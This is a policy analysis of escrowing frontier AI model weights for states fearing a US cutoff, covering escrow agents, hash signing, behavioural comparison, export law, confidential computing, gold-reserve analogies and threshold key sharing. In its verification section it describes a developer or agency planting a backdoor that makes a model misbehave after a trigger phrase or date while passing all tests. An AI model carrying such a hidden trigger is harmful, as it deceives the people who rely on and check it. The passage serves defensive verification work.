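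Escode quotes £750 to £1,250 to set up an agreement, £1,400 to £1,850 a year to maintain it, and from £1,500 to more than £15,000 for testing. The customer typically pays the annual fee, so the protection continues if the developer runs short of money. These prices are reasonable for payroll software, but they would not pay for defences against a state. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* page lists its more expensive plan at $1,019 a month. Codekeeper would need more than 1,200 customers on that plan to cover the $15 million a year that 30 AI specialists might cost.

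The contract also limits what the agent owes if something goes wrong, and no agent of this size could compensate a developer for a stolen frontier model. A group of states could pay one of these companies far more to build a proper vault. That would mean creating a new high-security institution inside a private company, whose existing business would contribute mostly lawyers and paperwork.

### What the agents sell for AI

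For an AI system, Escode's deposit includes the weights, the training settings, the hardware requirements and "training data schemas", which document how the developer organised and cleaned its data. The guide says this lets a customer maintain or rebuild the model. That is optimistic for a frontier model, because a schema describes the training data but does not contain it, and few customers could afford the computing power to retrain the model. A beneficiary state with such a deposit could run and adapt the model but not produce its successor.

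Many AI products are programs that send each request to someone else's model over the internet. For these, Escode's deposit includes the digital keys that give access to the underlying model. If a Spanish hospital's supplier went bankrupt, such a key would keep the software working. But the key would have stopped working on the evening of the June 2026 order, along with everyone else's.

Codekeeper is more explicit about this limit. It offers to store models, prompts, workflows and the arrangements for running them, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the platforms it covers. But it states in its FAQ that a customer cannot deposit the weights of a model it uses through a provider. The customer can deposit only what it has built around the model, plus any adapted versions it has the right to deposit. After a release, its engineers would connect these materials to the same model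 or another one.

Neither agent claims on these pages to hold a frontier developer's main weights, though a developer could have deposited them confidentially. But a secret deposit with no named beneficiary would be no use to a state that feared a cutoff.

Codekeeper's most expensive service, which starts at $1,799, pays for a failed provider's servers and keeps them running for an agreed period. This is close to the running service that a depositor might accept. It works when the problem is an unpaid bill, but not when a government has told the company that owns the servers to stop.

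The agents' existing services could still make a cutoff less damaging. A ministry that had its prompts, test questions and workflows in escrow could move to another model in days or weeks instead of months, though it would have to accept that the new model behaved differently. It would need no American licence for most of this material, which belongs to the ministry or its suppliers.

### Checking the file

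Escode's most basic test confirms that the files are readable, undamaged and free of malware. Agents can check for damage with a cryptographic hash, a secure kind of checksum that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

A frontier model comes in many files, and an attacker could replace one of them. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, therefore lists every file with its hash and adds a digital signature covering the whole list. If someone changes, adds or removes a file, the package no longer matches the signed list. The signature also shows that whoever controls the developer's signing key approved this package.

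But a valid signature, like a plain checksum, doesn't prove that the package contains the right model. A draft standard that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, uses a signed hash of the weights and explicitly excludes tests of the model's behaviour.

### Rebuilding the system

A stronger test is to build the product from the deposit alone. Escode's engineers compile the source code into a program that a computer can run and check whether it works. They can also simulate the loss of a cloud service and try to restore it, or check whether the instructions are clear enough for an outside developer to follow. Codekeeper uses AI agents for up to four rebuilds a year, but only for "supported technology stacks".

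The equivalent test for model weights is to load the model on clean machines, using only the deposited software, and have it answer questions. The testers should disconnect the machines from the internet and get no help from the developer. Otherwise the software might fetch a missing component from the developer's servers without the testers noticing, pass the test, and then fail when access to those servers is cut off.

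A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each have only slightly more than that in total, so the testers would probably want 16 chips across two servers. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, renting them for a week would cost about $8,000, which is within Escode's usual range for testing, but it would put a readable copy of the weights on a cloud company's machines. Buying the chips at $40,000 each would cost $640,000, and few customers of an ordinary escrow agent would pay for that.

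A successful rebuild proves that the deposit contains a complete, working model, but that model could be older or weaker than the one the developer sells.

### Comparing the deposit with the live model

To find out, the testers have to put the same questions to the deposited model and the public one. Suppose the public model answers a share p of them correctly, and the testers want to notice if the deposited model's share is lower by d. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need roughly 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d² questions for each model.

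If the live model scores 80%, detecting a five-point drop takes about 1,000 questions, and detecting a one-point drop takes about 25,000. Comparing the two models question by question would reduce these numbers somewhat. Either test is affordable, so a developer would have trouble passing off a much weaker model. A difference of a fraction of a point could escape notice, but it would matter little to most users.

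The testers should use ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify. A developer that recognised the testers could give them a worse version of the public model to match the weakened deposit. The testers also need to finish before any cutoff, since afterwards there may be no live model to compare with the deposit.

Safeguards make the comparison harder. Because of Fable 5's classifiers, testers using the public service would learn little about the model's full hacking ability. A depositor could weaken that ability in the deposited copy, perhaps at its government's request, and the testers would not detect it. The deposit agreement should either openly accept the weaker version or give the testers access to the live model without its classifiers.

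Deliberate sabotage is the most difficult problem. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or date and then give bad answers. Such a model could have a valid signature, load without trouble and match the live service on every test question. Testers can look for signs of tampering, but no known test can rule it out. A company would risk its reputation by doing this, but an intelligence agency that secretly altered the deposit might not care about the company's reputation.

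### ICANN's escrow of domain names

Private agents also hold data for a public purpose under rules set by someone else. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, coordinates the internet's domain names. Companies called registrars sell the names, and others called registries run the endings, such as .com. If one of these companies fails and its records disappear, people may have trouble proving which names are theirs.

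ICANN's contracts had for years required registrars to put their records in escrow, but ICANN had no working escrow programme when RegisterFly, an American registrar, collapsed in 2007. Many customers lost control of their domain names. ICANN then appointed Iron Mountain, a US storage company, to hold registrars' data at ICANN's expense.

The rules for registries of newer domain endings are stricter. A registry sends its agent a deposit every day, and the agent checks it and reports the result to ICANN. If the registry goes bankrupt, loses its contract or stops making valid deposits, ICANN can demand the data and the agent has 24 hours to provide it. ICANN also keeps operators on standby to take over. In December 2017 it put one of them, Britain's Nominet, in charge of .wed after the original registry failed.

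A weight escrow could divide the work in the same way. A public body would write the contract, approve several agents and decide when to demand the weights, while the agents would store and test them. The standby operators may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because released data is of no use until somebody runs it.

ICANN can enforce all this because a registry cannot operate without a contract with ICANN. No comparable body can put an AI developer out of business for missing a deposit. The nearest substitute is purchasing power. If the EU and its members refused to buy important services from developers without an approved escrow, those developers would have a commercial reason to comply, though they would still need their own governments' permission. Registration data is also much less dangerous than a frontier model, so ICANN never had to find agents that could withstand a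 foreign intelligence agency.

### When someone buys the agent

In 2021 the British cybersecurity company NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business for about $220 million. Deposits made with an American company, including those for ICANN, passed to a British one. NCC later named its escrow business Escode, and by 2025 was trying to sell it.

Nothing suggests that these dealings harmed any deposit. But a customer who had placed copies with both companies to avoid relying on a single agent was now doing just that. A weight escrow could lose its independence in the same way. If an American company bought a European agent, the US government could pressure the new parent, and the beneficiary states would have no vote on the sale.

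Escode's guide lists a change in the developer's ownership as a possible ground for release, so customers regard ownership as a risk. A weight escrow should treat a change in the agent's ownership the same way. The beneficiary states could have the right to approve any buyer and, if they refused, to move the weights and keys to another custodian before the sale went through. A foundation or a company owned by several governments would be harder to buy, but it would lose some of the independence from governments that makes a private agent attractive.

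An approval right does not protect against a hidden owner like the CIA at Crypto AG. Regular checks on who ultimately owns the agent, who lends it money and who services its machines would at least make such an owner harder to hide.

### Microsoft's backup code in Switzerland

The closest thing to an escrow against a government order is a promise Microsoft made on 30 April 2025. It said it would store backup copies of its code in "a secure repository in Switzerland". If a court ever required Microsoft to suspend services in Europe, European partners would have the legal rights to access and use the code.

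Microsoft did not name an outside holder, so it would apparently be both depositor and custodian of the code. The partners would then depend on Microsoft to open the repository while it was under American orders. Their legal rights could help them in a European court, but would not give them the files immediately.

The condition about a court order is also too narrow. Commerce stopped Anthropic's service in June 2026 with a letter, without going to court. Microsoft has promised to contest such an order, but might have to obey it while the case continued. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the continuity arrangements would begin "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune. Litigation could take months, and customers might have no service in the meantime.

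There is little public evidence that the repository exists. In February 2026, Microsoft still said that it "will store" the copies (Microsoft, 2026). Two months later, the progress report *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) confirmed that the commitment to fight suspension orders was now in contracts with European governments and the European Commission, but did not mention the Swiss copies. Microsoft may have made the deposit without announcing it.

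In November 2025 Microsoft signed an agreement with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that runs Microsoft's software for German public authorities. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) says the agreement is meant to ensure continuity if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. That covers more than Microsoft's original promise, because sanctions can be imposed without a court order. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reported that Delos could access and use the necessary Microsoft code in an emergency. According to heise online's *SAP*, Delos has also said that Microsoft will give the German authorities the source code of all updates, which would mean that some code regularly leaves Microsoft's possession.

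*National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025), from Delos's operating partner Arvato Systems, called the agreement "a theoretical safeguard" whose practical details were still undefined. Delos offers only some of Microsoft's services, and moving a large administration to it would take a lot of work and time, so a customer that started only after the cutoff would probably be too late.

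Microsoft has since put more effort into software that customers run themselves. In October 2026 it announced that customers would be able to switch systems in their own data centres from connected to offline, initially as a public preview, according to PCtipp's *Microsoft erweitert sein Angebot für digitale Souveränität*. It also planned a general release of a product for running AI models there. For the models it covers, this protects customers better than a sealed copy in Switzerland, because they already have the software running when the order arrives. The owner of a closed frontier model would have to trust each of those customers with its weights.

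### How far American export law follows a copy

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to American technology wherever it is. If Anthropic sent its weights to an agent in London, the transfer would be an export, and if the agent then sent them to Spain, that would be a re-export. Whether either step needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. The regulations generally don't cover weights that a developer has published for anyone to download.

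The Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025, which never took full effect, also included a control on closed weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including some trained abroad with advanced American chips or other hardware made with American technology. A future government could revive this control, and a European developer that relied on American chips would then need to consider US law before placing its model in escrow.

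One exception in the regulations seems to suit escrow. Since 2016 they have not counted sending or storing encrypted technology abroad as an export, provided the encryption meets certain standards, only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it, and the copy is not deliberately stored in Russia or certain other countries. A developer could test its model with American staff in the United States, encrypt it there, and perhaps send the encrypted file to London without a licence.

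But the exception would not allow a release, because giving a foreigner the key normally requires the same permission as giving them the weights. It also would not cover an agent that held both the key and the file. If the key stays in the United States, the file in London is useless during a cutoff. While relations are good, the beneficiary states should therefore obtain a licence to move the key abroad. The key would still work if Washington later revoked the licence and made using the key illegal.

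The June 2026 letter was addressed to Anthropic, so it would not automatically have imposed the same licence requirement on an independent agent that already had a copy of the weights. But Commerce could have sent the agent its own letter the same day. Washington would consider that letter as binding on an agent in Zurich as on one in London, despite Swiss neutrality, because the weights would still be American technology.

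An agent with no American staff, customers, bank accounts or suppliers could ignore the letter more safely than one with a New York office. But the Commerce Department could still bar it from receiving American technology, including chips and new versions of the model. Few private companies would accept that risk for one client, and most would ask their lawyers to find a reason to wait.

The agent could also face a lawsuit for waiting. If a contract is governed by English law and is to be performed in England, English courts generally don't excuse a company from performing it merely because a foreign country has forbidden it to. Escrow agents usually protect themselves with a clause that lets them obey sanctions and export laws. In a weight escrow, that clause could defeat the purpose of the agreement, so the beneficiary states should insist on reading it before they sign.

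European companies have been in this position before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to honour their contracts. When the companies began delivering, the United States restricted their access to American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the ban in November.

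The companies delivered because their own governments ordered them to. Britain still has the law it used, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid companies to comply with certain foreign trade measures. An agent in London would be much more likely to release the weights if the British government had agreed in advance to issue such an order and cover the agent's losses. But the agent would then depend on a government's willingness to oppose Washington, and choosing a private company was supposed to avoid that kind of dependence.

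### Limiting where the weights can run

A depositor might agree more easily if the released model could run only on approved machines. Ordinary encryption alone can't ensure this. The *Confidential Inference Paper* on Anthropic's website explains that a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them to calculate an answer.

Confidential computing tries to do this inside a part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read:

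1. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a report with a secret key built in by its manufacturer.
2. A key server checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved chips and software.
3. If they match, the server sends the decryption key to the protected part of the chip.
4. The weights are readable only there, and the user receives only the model's answers.

A custodian could run the key server and approve a beneficiary's data centre before any cutoff. The beneficiary would supply the chips and electricity but would never have a readable copy of the weights. A developer could use the same signed reports to prove that its public servers had loaded weights with the same hash as the deposit.

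The technology is still young. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) says it was extended to AI chips in 2023 and points out that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre running them. The signed report identifies the chip but doesn't show where it is, so the custodian would still need inspectors or cameras to confirm that nobody had moved it. The building's owner would also have years to attack the hardware in private.

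Whoever controls the key server can also switch the model off. *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to let other people run a model while it stays "loyal" to its owner. This would suit a developer worried about unpaid use, but in a cutoff a beneficiary needs the model to keep working against the owner's wishes. The key server must therefore belong to the custodian, and the approved machines should be able to restart without contacting the developer or the chip's manufacturer. If they need a new certificate from an American chip company each month, the US government could stop the model by blocking the certificates.

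## Gold reserves spread across several vaults

A beneficiary state could use several custodians, each in a different country. Central banks have long stored gold this way. Germany keeps its reserve, the world's second largest, in Frankfurt, New York and London, and Germans have argued since 2012 about whether the foreign vaults protect the gold or endanger it. Storing model weights abroad would raise the same question, with the added difficulty that each custodian would need a full copy of the model rather than a share of it, as with gold.

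### Why Germany kept its gold abroad

West Germany acquired most of its gold between the 1950s and the early 1970s, when it exported far more than it imported. Carl-Ludwig Thiele, the board member responsible for the gold at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, explains in *Transparency* (2017) that it at first stayed at the foreign central banks where Germany had acquired it. Leaving it there made sense during the Cold War, because vaults in New York, London and Paris were out of the Soviet army's reach. Until 1997 Frankfurt held only 77 tonnes. In 2000 the Bundesbank moved 930 tonnes there from London, according to *Europe sent its gold to the U.S. for safe keeping* (Ma, 2026).

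More than two thirds of the gold was still abroad at the end of 2011, according to the Bundesbank (2011). The table compares its 2011 figures with its figures after a second move, which ended in 2017.

| Vault | Tonnes at the end of 2011 | Tonnes after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 1,036 (31%) | 1,710 (50.6%) |
| New York | 1,536 (45%) | 1,236 (36.6%) |
| London | 450 (13%) | 432 (12.8%) |
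| Paris | 374 (11%) | none |
| Total | 3,396 | 3,378 |

### The audit dispute

In autumn 2012 Germany's federal auditors told lawmakers that nobody had ever physically checked the country's gold abroad for authenticity or weight, according to DW's *All that glitters not gold?* (2012). The Bundesbank based its accounts on the foreign central banks' annual written confirmations of how many ounces they held. It replied that this was legal, that the audit requested was not common practice among central banks, and that the custodians' integrity was "beyond reproach". DW's *Tracing treasures* reported that the auditors did not doubt the custodians either, but wanted stricter controls.

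Germans had difficulty inspecting the gold. Officials in Paris turned away a group of German lawmakers, saying that their vaults were not open to visitors. *Germans demand bullion back*, a trade-press article based on reporting by Der Spiegel, says the New York Fed refused full access even to Bundesbank staff. But in an interview published as *Buba explains why US only gave Germany back 5 tonnes of gold*, Thiele said that staff at the New York vault took out bars his team had selected and reweighed them during his visit. These accounts are compatible, because a custodian can show visitors some bars without letting them inspect the whole stock. The contract was confidential.

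The Bundesbank agreed to ship 150 tonnes of gold home from New York over three years and melt the bars down to test them. It later published a list of all its bars, which covered about 270,000 bars on some 2,400 pages.

When a state stores copies of a model in several vaults, the original contracts should give it the right to inspect each copy. If it waits until it doubts a custodian, it will need that custodian's permission to inspect. A custodian could also publish a hash of every copy, as the Bundesbank published a list of its gold bars, without revealing anything about the model.

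### The move to Frankfurt

In January 2013 the Bundesbank (2013) announced a larger plan to store half of Germany's gold in Frankfurt by 2020, bringing home 300 tonnes from New York and all 374 tonnes from Paris. Germany had kept gold in foreign financial centres so that it could quickly exchange it for foreign currency, but Paris no longer served that purpose because France now used the euro too. Thiele also attributes the move to the German public's confidence, the end of the Cold War, and spare room in Frankfurt.

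Only 37 tonnes arrived in the first year, five of them from New York, and Thiele had to explain the slow start to journalists. The Bundesbank then moved 120 tonnes in 2014, 210 in 2015, 216 in 2016 and the last 91 in 2017, about three years ahead of schedule.

The Bundesbank left some of its gold abroad to have it ready for a crisis. According to a Bundesbank interview reposted by BullionStar, a gold dealer, Germany could pledge this gold or exchange it directly for foreign currency. Storage costs hardly affect the decision. The International Herald Tribune's *Germany Will Cart Home Some of Its Buried Treasure* (2013) reports that the Bank of England charged about €550,000 a year to store gold worth €17.6 billion at the end of 2011, a fee of about 0.003% of the gold's value. Model weights would be much more expensive to spread across vaults. Every full copy needs its own guards, isolated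 machines and security tests, so three vaults would cost nearly three times as much as one.

### The renewed debate over New York

The argument resumed after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Markus Ferber, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said Trump might one day have "creative ideas" about foreign gold, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In October 2025 the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, said there was "no cause for concern", Firstpost reported.

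Calls to withdraw Germany's gold from the United States grew louder in January 2026, during a dispute over Trump's ambitions in Greenland. Emanuel Mönch, a former head of research at the Bundesbank, said storing so much gold there seemed risky, according to junge Welt's *Debatte über Abzug der deutschen Goldreserven aus den USA* (2026). The Greens' finance spokeswoman also suggested moving it, while both governing parties wanted to leave it there. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, argued that Germany owns the gold but does not have unrestricted physical control of it, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. The economist Clemens Fuest warned that a withdrawal would "only pour oil on the fire".

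Fuest's point would also apply to a weight escrow. The parties should settle the number and location of the copies while negotiating the agreement, because a request for another copy abroad, which looks prudent at that stage, looks like an accusation during a dispute.

The Bundesbank's main argument for keeping gold in New York, as Ma reports it, is that the United States would hurt itself if it shook the confidence of financial markets. This is fairly persuasive for gold, since many countries keep theirs in the same vault and would notice. It is less reassuring for AI, because Washington went ahead with the June 2026 cutoff even though it was bound to make American AI look unreliable.

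Nagel also told a conference in Italy in October 2026 that governments can freeze securities and deposits held abroad, but that physical gold at home does not face that risk, according to Kitco News' *Central banks aren't done with gold as geopolitical risks reshape reserves* (2026). This argument is in some tension with his defence of keeping gold in New York, and only half of Germany's gold is at home.

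### The Netherlands, Poland and India

The Dutch central bank (DNB) responded to the same worries by moving about 86 tonnes of gold from New York and Ottawa to London between March and August 2026, citing "increasing geopolitical unrest" (DNB, 2026). London is the main market for physical gold, and DNB said it could not use gold in North America as quickly in a crisis. The share held in the Netherlands stayed at 30.8%. In 2014, DNB had taken the more conventional step of moving 122.5 tonnes from New York to Amsterdam.

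In 2026 the Dutch central bank (DNB) moved gold from North America to London in two ways. It sold about 59 tonnes in New York and bought the same amount in London. It also shipped more than 27 tonnes from North America to its own vault in Zeist, and sent a similar amount of gold that met modern trading standards from Zeist to London. DNB wanted experience of both methods in case a future crisis ruled one of them out.

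Poland moved about 100 tonnes from the Bank of England to Warsaw in 2019, and its central bank governor, Adam Glapiński, presented the gold as a symbol of the country's strength. India moved about 100 tonnes home from Britain in the year to March 2024. Its central bank governor, Shaktikanta Das, said that India had enough storage capacity and that nobody should read more into the move. That may be true, but the move came soon after the United States and its allies froze Russia's reserves, which gave every central bank outside that group a reason to consider where it kept its gold.

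France went furthest in keeping its gold at home. It took its last 129 tonnes out of New York between July 2025 and January 2026 and now keeps all 2,437 tonnes in Paris, according to *Why European Central Banks Want Their Gold Back* (Njiraini, 2026).

According to *Bringing it Home*, an In Gold We Trust report for investors, central banks have repatriated more than 1,800 tonnes of gold since 2011. The report finds that auditors and opposition politicians often push for these moves and that central banks typically resist them, a pattern that fits Germany well.

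### The 2026 survey of central banks

The World Gold Council, which represents gold-mining companies, surveys central banks every year. Its *Strategic considerations in gold reserves management* (2026) reports that the 2026 survey had 76 respondents, 18 from advanced economies and 58 from emerging and developing ones. The figures below come from the council's *Technical and operational considerations of gold reserves management* (2026) and Miningmx's *Central banks likely to increase gold reserves in next 12 months* (2026).

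| Where respondents store at least some gold | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 64% | 57% |
| At home | 59% | 49% |
| New York Fed | 17% | 14% |
| Swiss National Bank | 12% | 6% |
| Preferred not to answer | 8% | 20% |

A further 16% named the Bank for International Settlements in 2026, Business Today (2026) reported.

Most of the declines probably come from the banks that refused to answer. Among the banks that answered, the Bank of England's share was about 70% in 2025 and 71% in 2026, New York's stayed around 18%, and home storage slipped from 64% to 61%. Only the Swiss decline remains large, but 6% of 76 respondents is four or five banks. The rise in refusals suggests that central banks now regard the location of their gold as more sensitive.

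In 2026, 10% of respondents said they had added or changed overseas storage locations in the past year, up from 2%, and 9% said they had increased storage at home, up from 5%. Each group is only seven or eight banks. Kitco News' *More central banks signal plans to increase gold holdings, WGC survey shows* (2026) reports that the council did not ask where repatriated gold had come from, so the survey doesn't show how much left New York.

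### Market access and political exposure

Gold is safest from foreign governments when held at home and easiest to sell when held in London. When India ran short of foreign currency in 1991, it had to fly about 47 tonnes to London as security for a loan. Venezuela brought 160 tonnes home in 2011 and 2012 but left about 31 tonnes at the Bank of England, which from late 2018 would not release them to Nicolás Maduro's government. Britain stopped recognising Maduro as president soon afterwards.

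Russia kept its gold at home, so the US and its allies could not freeze it in 2022, although their sanctions made it harder to sell. They did freeze about $300 billion of its other reserves. Russia had spent years moving money out of dollars and into euros and other currencies, but this did not help much because the governments behind those currencies acted together.

A weight escrow could easily repeat Russia's mistake by choosing custodians that can all be pressured at once. Vaults in London, Zurich and Singapore would probably all depend on American chips, so Washington could put pressure on all three custodians on the same day. Germany's Cold War vaults likewise protected its gold from the Soviet Union but not from Germany's own allies. The parties should identify the government most likely to block a release and choose at least one host that it would find hard to pressure.

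The nearest equivalent of London's gold market is a data centre that can run the model. A copy in a remote mountain vault might be very secure, but the beneficiary could sooner use a copy stored next to machines the custodian had already approved.

### Dividing gold and copying weights

Suppose a central bank keeps equal amounts of gold in four vaults. If one host blocks access, the bank loses the use of a quarter of its reserve, and a thief who empties one vault gets a quarter. If all four vaults are equally risky, spreading the gold does not change the average loss but makes losing everything much less likely. A similar split saved part of the Czechoslovak central bank's London gold in 1939.

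If each vault holds a full copy of the model, one theft exposes the whole model, but access survives as long as one vault can release its copy. Let b be the chance that a vault cannot release its copy when asked, and t the chance that somebody steals that copy while the model is still valuable. For n independent vaults, the chance that none can release its copy is bⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. The table uses illustrative values of 20% for b and 2% for t.

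| Full copies (n) | No vault can release | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 7.8% |

The second copy reduces the risk of losing access by 16 percentage points and adds about two points to the risk of theft. The fourth adds about the same theft risk but reduces the risk of losing access by less than one point, so on these numbers there is little reason to keep more than two or three copies. The parties will still disagree, because the beneficiary gains the access and the depositor suffers most from a theft, so a depositor that reluctantly accepts one vault may refuse a second.

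Assuming that the vaults fail independently overstates the benefit of extra copies. If there is also a 5% chance that one action, such as American sanctions, blocks every vault at once, the risk of losing access never falls below 5% however many copies there are. The vaults would also differ in quality, and a competent thief would choose the weakest. One very good vault could therefore keep the model more secret than that vault plus two mediocre ones.

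After a theft, the parties might not know which custodian was responsible, since no copy would be missing. The depositor could mark each copy with different tiny, harmless changes to its numbers, so that a stolen model could be traced to its vault. A thief might remove these marks by training the model further, but would have to know or suspect they were there.

Cutting the file into four parts and storing one in each vault would be closer to what central banks do with gold. A thief who broke into one vault would not get a working model. But the beneficiary would need all four parts, so any one host could block a release. If the risk of this were 20% at each vault, a release would be blocked 59% of the time. Splitting a key cryptographically can avoid this by letting some of the holders unlock the model without the others.

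### What bringing it home achieves

Gold in a country's own vault needs no issuer, supplier or maintenance contract. France no longer needs anyone's permission to reach its gold, though it still needs a buyer if it wants to sell.

A state with a readable copy of the weights at home would no longer depend on the custodian, but it would still need chips and updates. Chips it already owned could run the model for years, though without new versions the model would probably lose its lead within months. Few depositors would agree to this, since they would lose control of the weights even if the state's access was never cut off.

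The Dutch example is more useful to a weight escrow than the French one, although DNB's easiest method would not work for weights. DNB could sell gold in New York and buy equally good gold in London, but only the developer can supply another copy of a closed model, so the copies have to be in the right places before a cutoff. The custodians could still follow DNB in practising two methods, by rehearsing delivery over a network and on a disk carried by courier.

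## Splitting control of the weights among several states

Every extra vault with a full copy of a model gives thieves another chance to steal it. States can avoid this by encrypting the weights and splitting the key among themselves, so that a fixed number of them must cooperate to unlock the model. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed such a rule for nine countries in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He designed the rule to restrain the United States inside a joint project, and it would not guarantee access to anyone outside that project.

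### The Forethought proposal

MacAskill's project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Five of its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence. The other four would be countries essential to the supply of advanced chips, and he suggests the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt its weights and distribute parts among the founders, if this were technically feasible, and two thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights. This is meant "to guard against defection by the US", for example if Washington took over the project's data centres after AGI had been created.

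The founders would also have kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, acknowledges in a footnote that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". It suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Giving nine governments kill switches is a danger to a state that depends on the service, because a single government might be able to turn it off, even though six would have to cooperate to unlock the weights.

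Countries outside the project would get much less than the founders. Those that agreed not to train frontier models could buy restricted access over the internet and would receive a share of the profits. They would have no share of the key and no right to the weights, so the project could cut them off as easily as Commerce did in June 2026.

The draft treaty at the end of the note omits the decryption rule. It requires a two-thirds vote to release a model's weights, with votes in proportion to investment, but the voting rule alone would not stop a founder that already had a readable copy. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and says he is sure many of the specifics are wrong, though the two-thirds rule is specific enough to test. He has also become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

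### How a threshold scheme works

MacAskill names Shamir's Secret Sharing in his footnotes as one way to enforce the rule. This threshold scheme divides a secret among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir described it in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*, for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate.

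The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many different lines pass through a single point. Suppose three states share a secret number, and any two of them should be able to recover it. The arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 16 and wraps around like a clock, so 17 becomes 0 and 18 becomes 1.

1. The secret is 11. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope of 5 and draws the line 11 + 5x. The secret is the height of the line where x is 0.
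2. State A receives the height at x = 1, which is 16. State B receives the height at x = 2, which is 21 and wraps around to 4. State C receives the height at x = 3, which is 26 and wraps around to 9.
3. B and C combine their shares. The line rises by 5 between their two points, so they step back twice from B's 4 and get −6, which wraps around to 11.
4. A alone knows only that the line has a height of 16 at x = 1. If the secret were 0 the slope would be 16, if it were 1 the slope would be 15, and so on. All 17 numbers remain equally likely.

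A threshold of three uses a parabola instead of a line, and a threshold of six uses a curve with powers of x up to x⁵. LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing* gives the general method. A real encryption key is a number of up to 78 digits, so a thief can't try every possibility.

The dealer could split the weights themselves, or encrypt the model once and split the key. Splitting the key is much easier, because the key is only 32 bytes long and fits on a smart card. Each of Shamir's shares is as long as the secret, so splitting a 1-terabyte model would produce nine 1-terabyte shares, and every new version would produce nine more. MacAskill writes about distributing "parts", which could mean either method.

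If only the key is split, the secrecy of the weights also depends on the encryption. That risk is small, because a thief who needed years to break the encryption would end up with an obsolete model. The location of the encrypted file matters more. If the only copy were in Virginia, the United States could block a release whatever the other eight holders did with their shares. Several holders should therefore each store the whole encrypted file, which is useless without the key.

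Creating a new key and nine new shares for each version would also be inconvenient. The holders could instead hold shares of one permanent private key, and the depositor could encrypt each version with the matching public key, which need not be secret. With a related technique called threshold decryption, each holder uses its share to compute part of the decryption. Combining six of these partial results unlocks one version without revealing the shares or unlocking any other version.

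### Six shares out of nine

A two-thirds threshold means six of the nine founders must take part to decrypt the weights, so the five English-speaking founders would need at least one of the other four. Any four founders could block a release by refusing to take part, since only five would be left. The United States, like any other single state, could not decrypt the weights alone or stop six others from doing so.

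Suppose, for illustration, that each holder, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of losing its share to a thief while the model is still valuable and an 80% chance of being willing and able to act when a release is due. If an event happens to each holder with probability p, the chance that it happens to at least k of n holders is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from n.

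| Shares needed, out of nine | Thieves get enough shares | A release succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equivalent to nine full copies) | 61% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 91% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 74% |
| 9 | one in a billion | 13% |

Under the 6-of-9 rule, theft is extremely unlikely, but a release fails about 9% of the time. On these numbers, five shares look like a better threshold for an access escrow, because only 2% of releases fail and the risk of theft stays below one in a thousand. But the five English-speaking founders could then open the weights without the other four, who might well accept a few more failed releases to prevent that.

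### When the holders are not independent

In a cutoff like the one in June 2026, the United States would be trying to prevent the release, so it would withhold its share. Six of the other eight founders would have to act. If each is still 80% likely to do so, a release succeeds about 80% of the time. If one ally also withholds its share, the chance falls to 58%, and if two do, it falls to 26%. If three do, a release is impossible.

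Washington would therefore have to win over only three of the eight governments, all of them close security partners of the United States, which has troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea. Pressure could also make every holder more reluctant at once. If the other eight founders were each 50% likely to act, a release would succeed about 14% of the time.

The risk of theft also rises when holders share systems. If the five English-speaking founders kept their shares on a common intelligence network, a single break-in would give a thief five of the six shares needed. If the network and each of the other four founders had an independent 10% chance of being breached, the thief would succeed about 3.4% of the time, more than 500 times the figure in the table.

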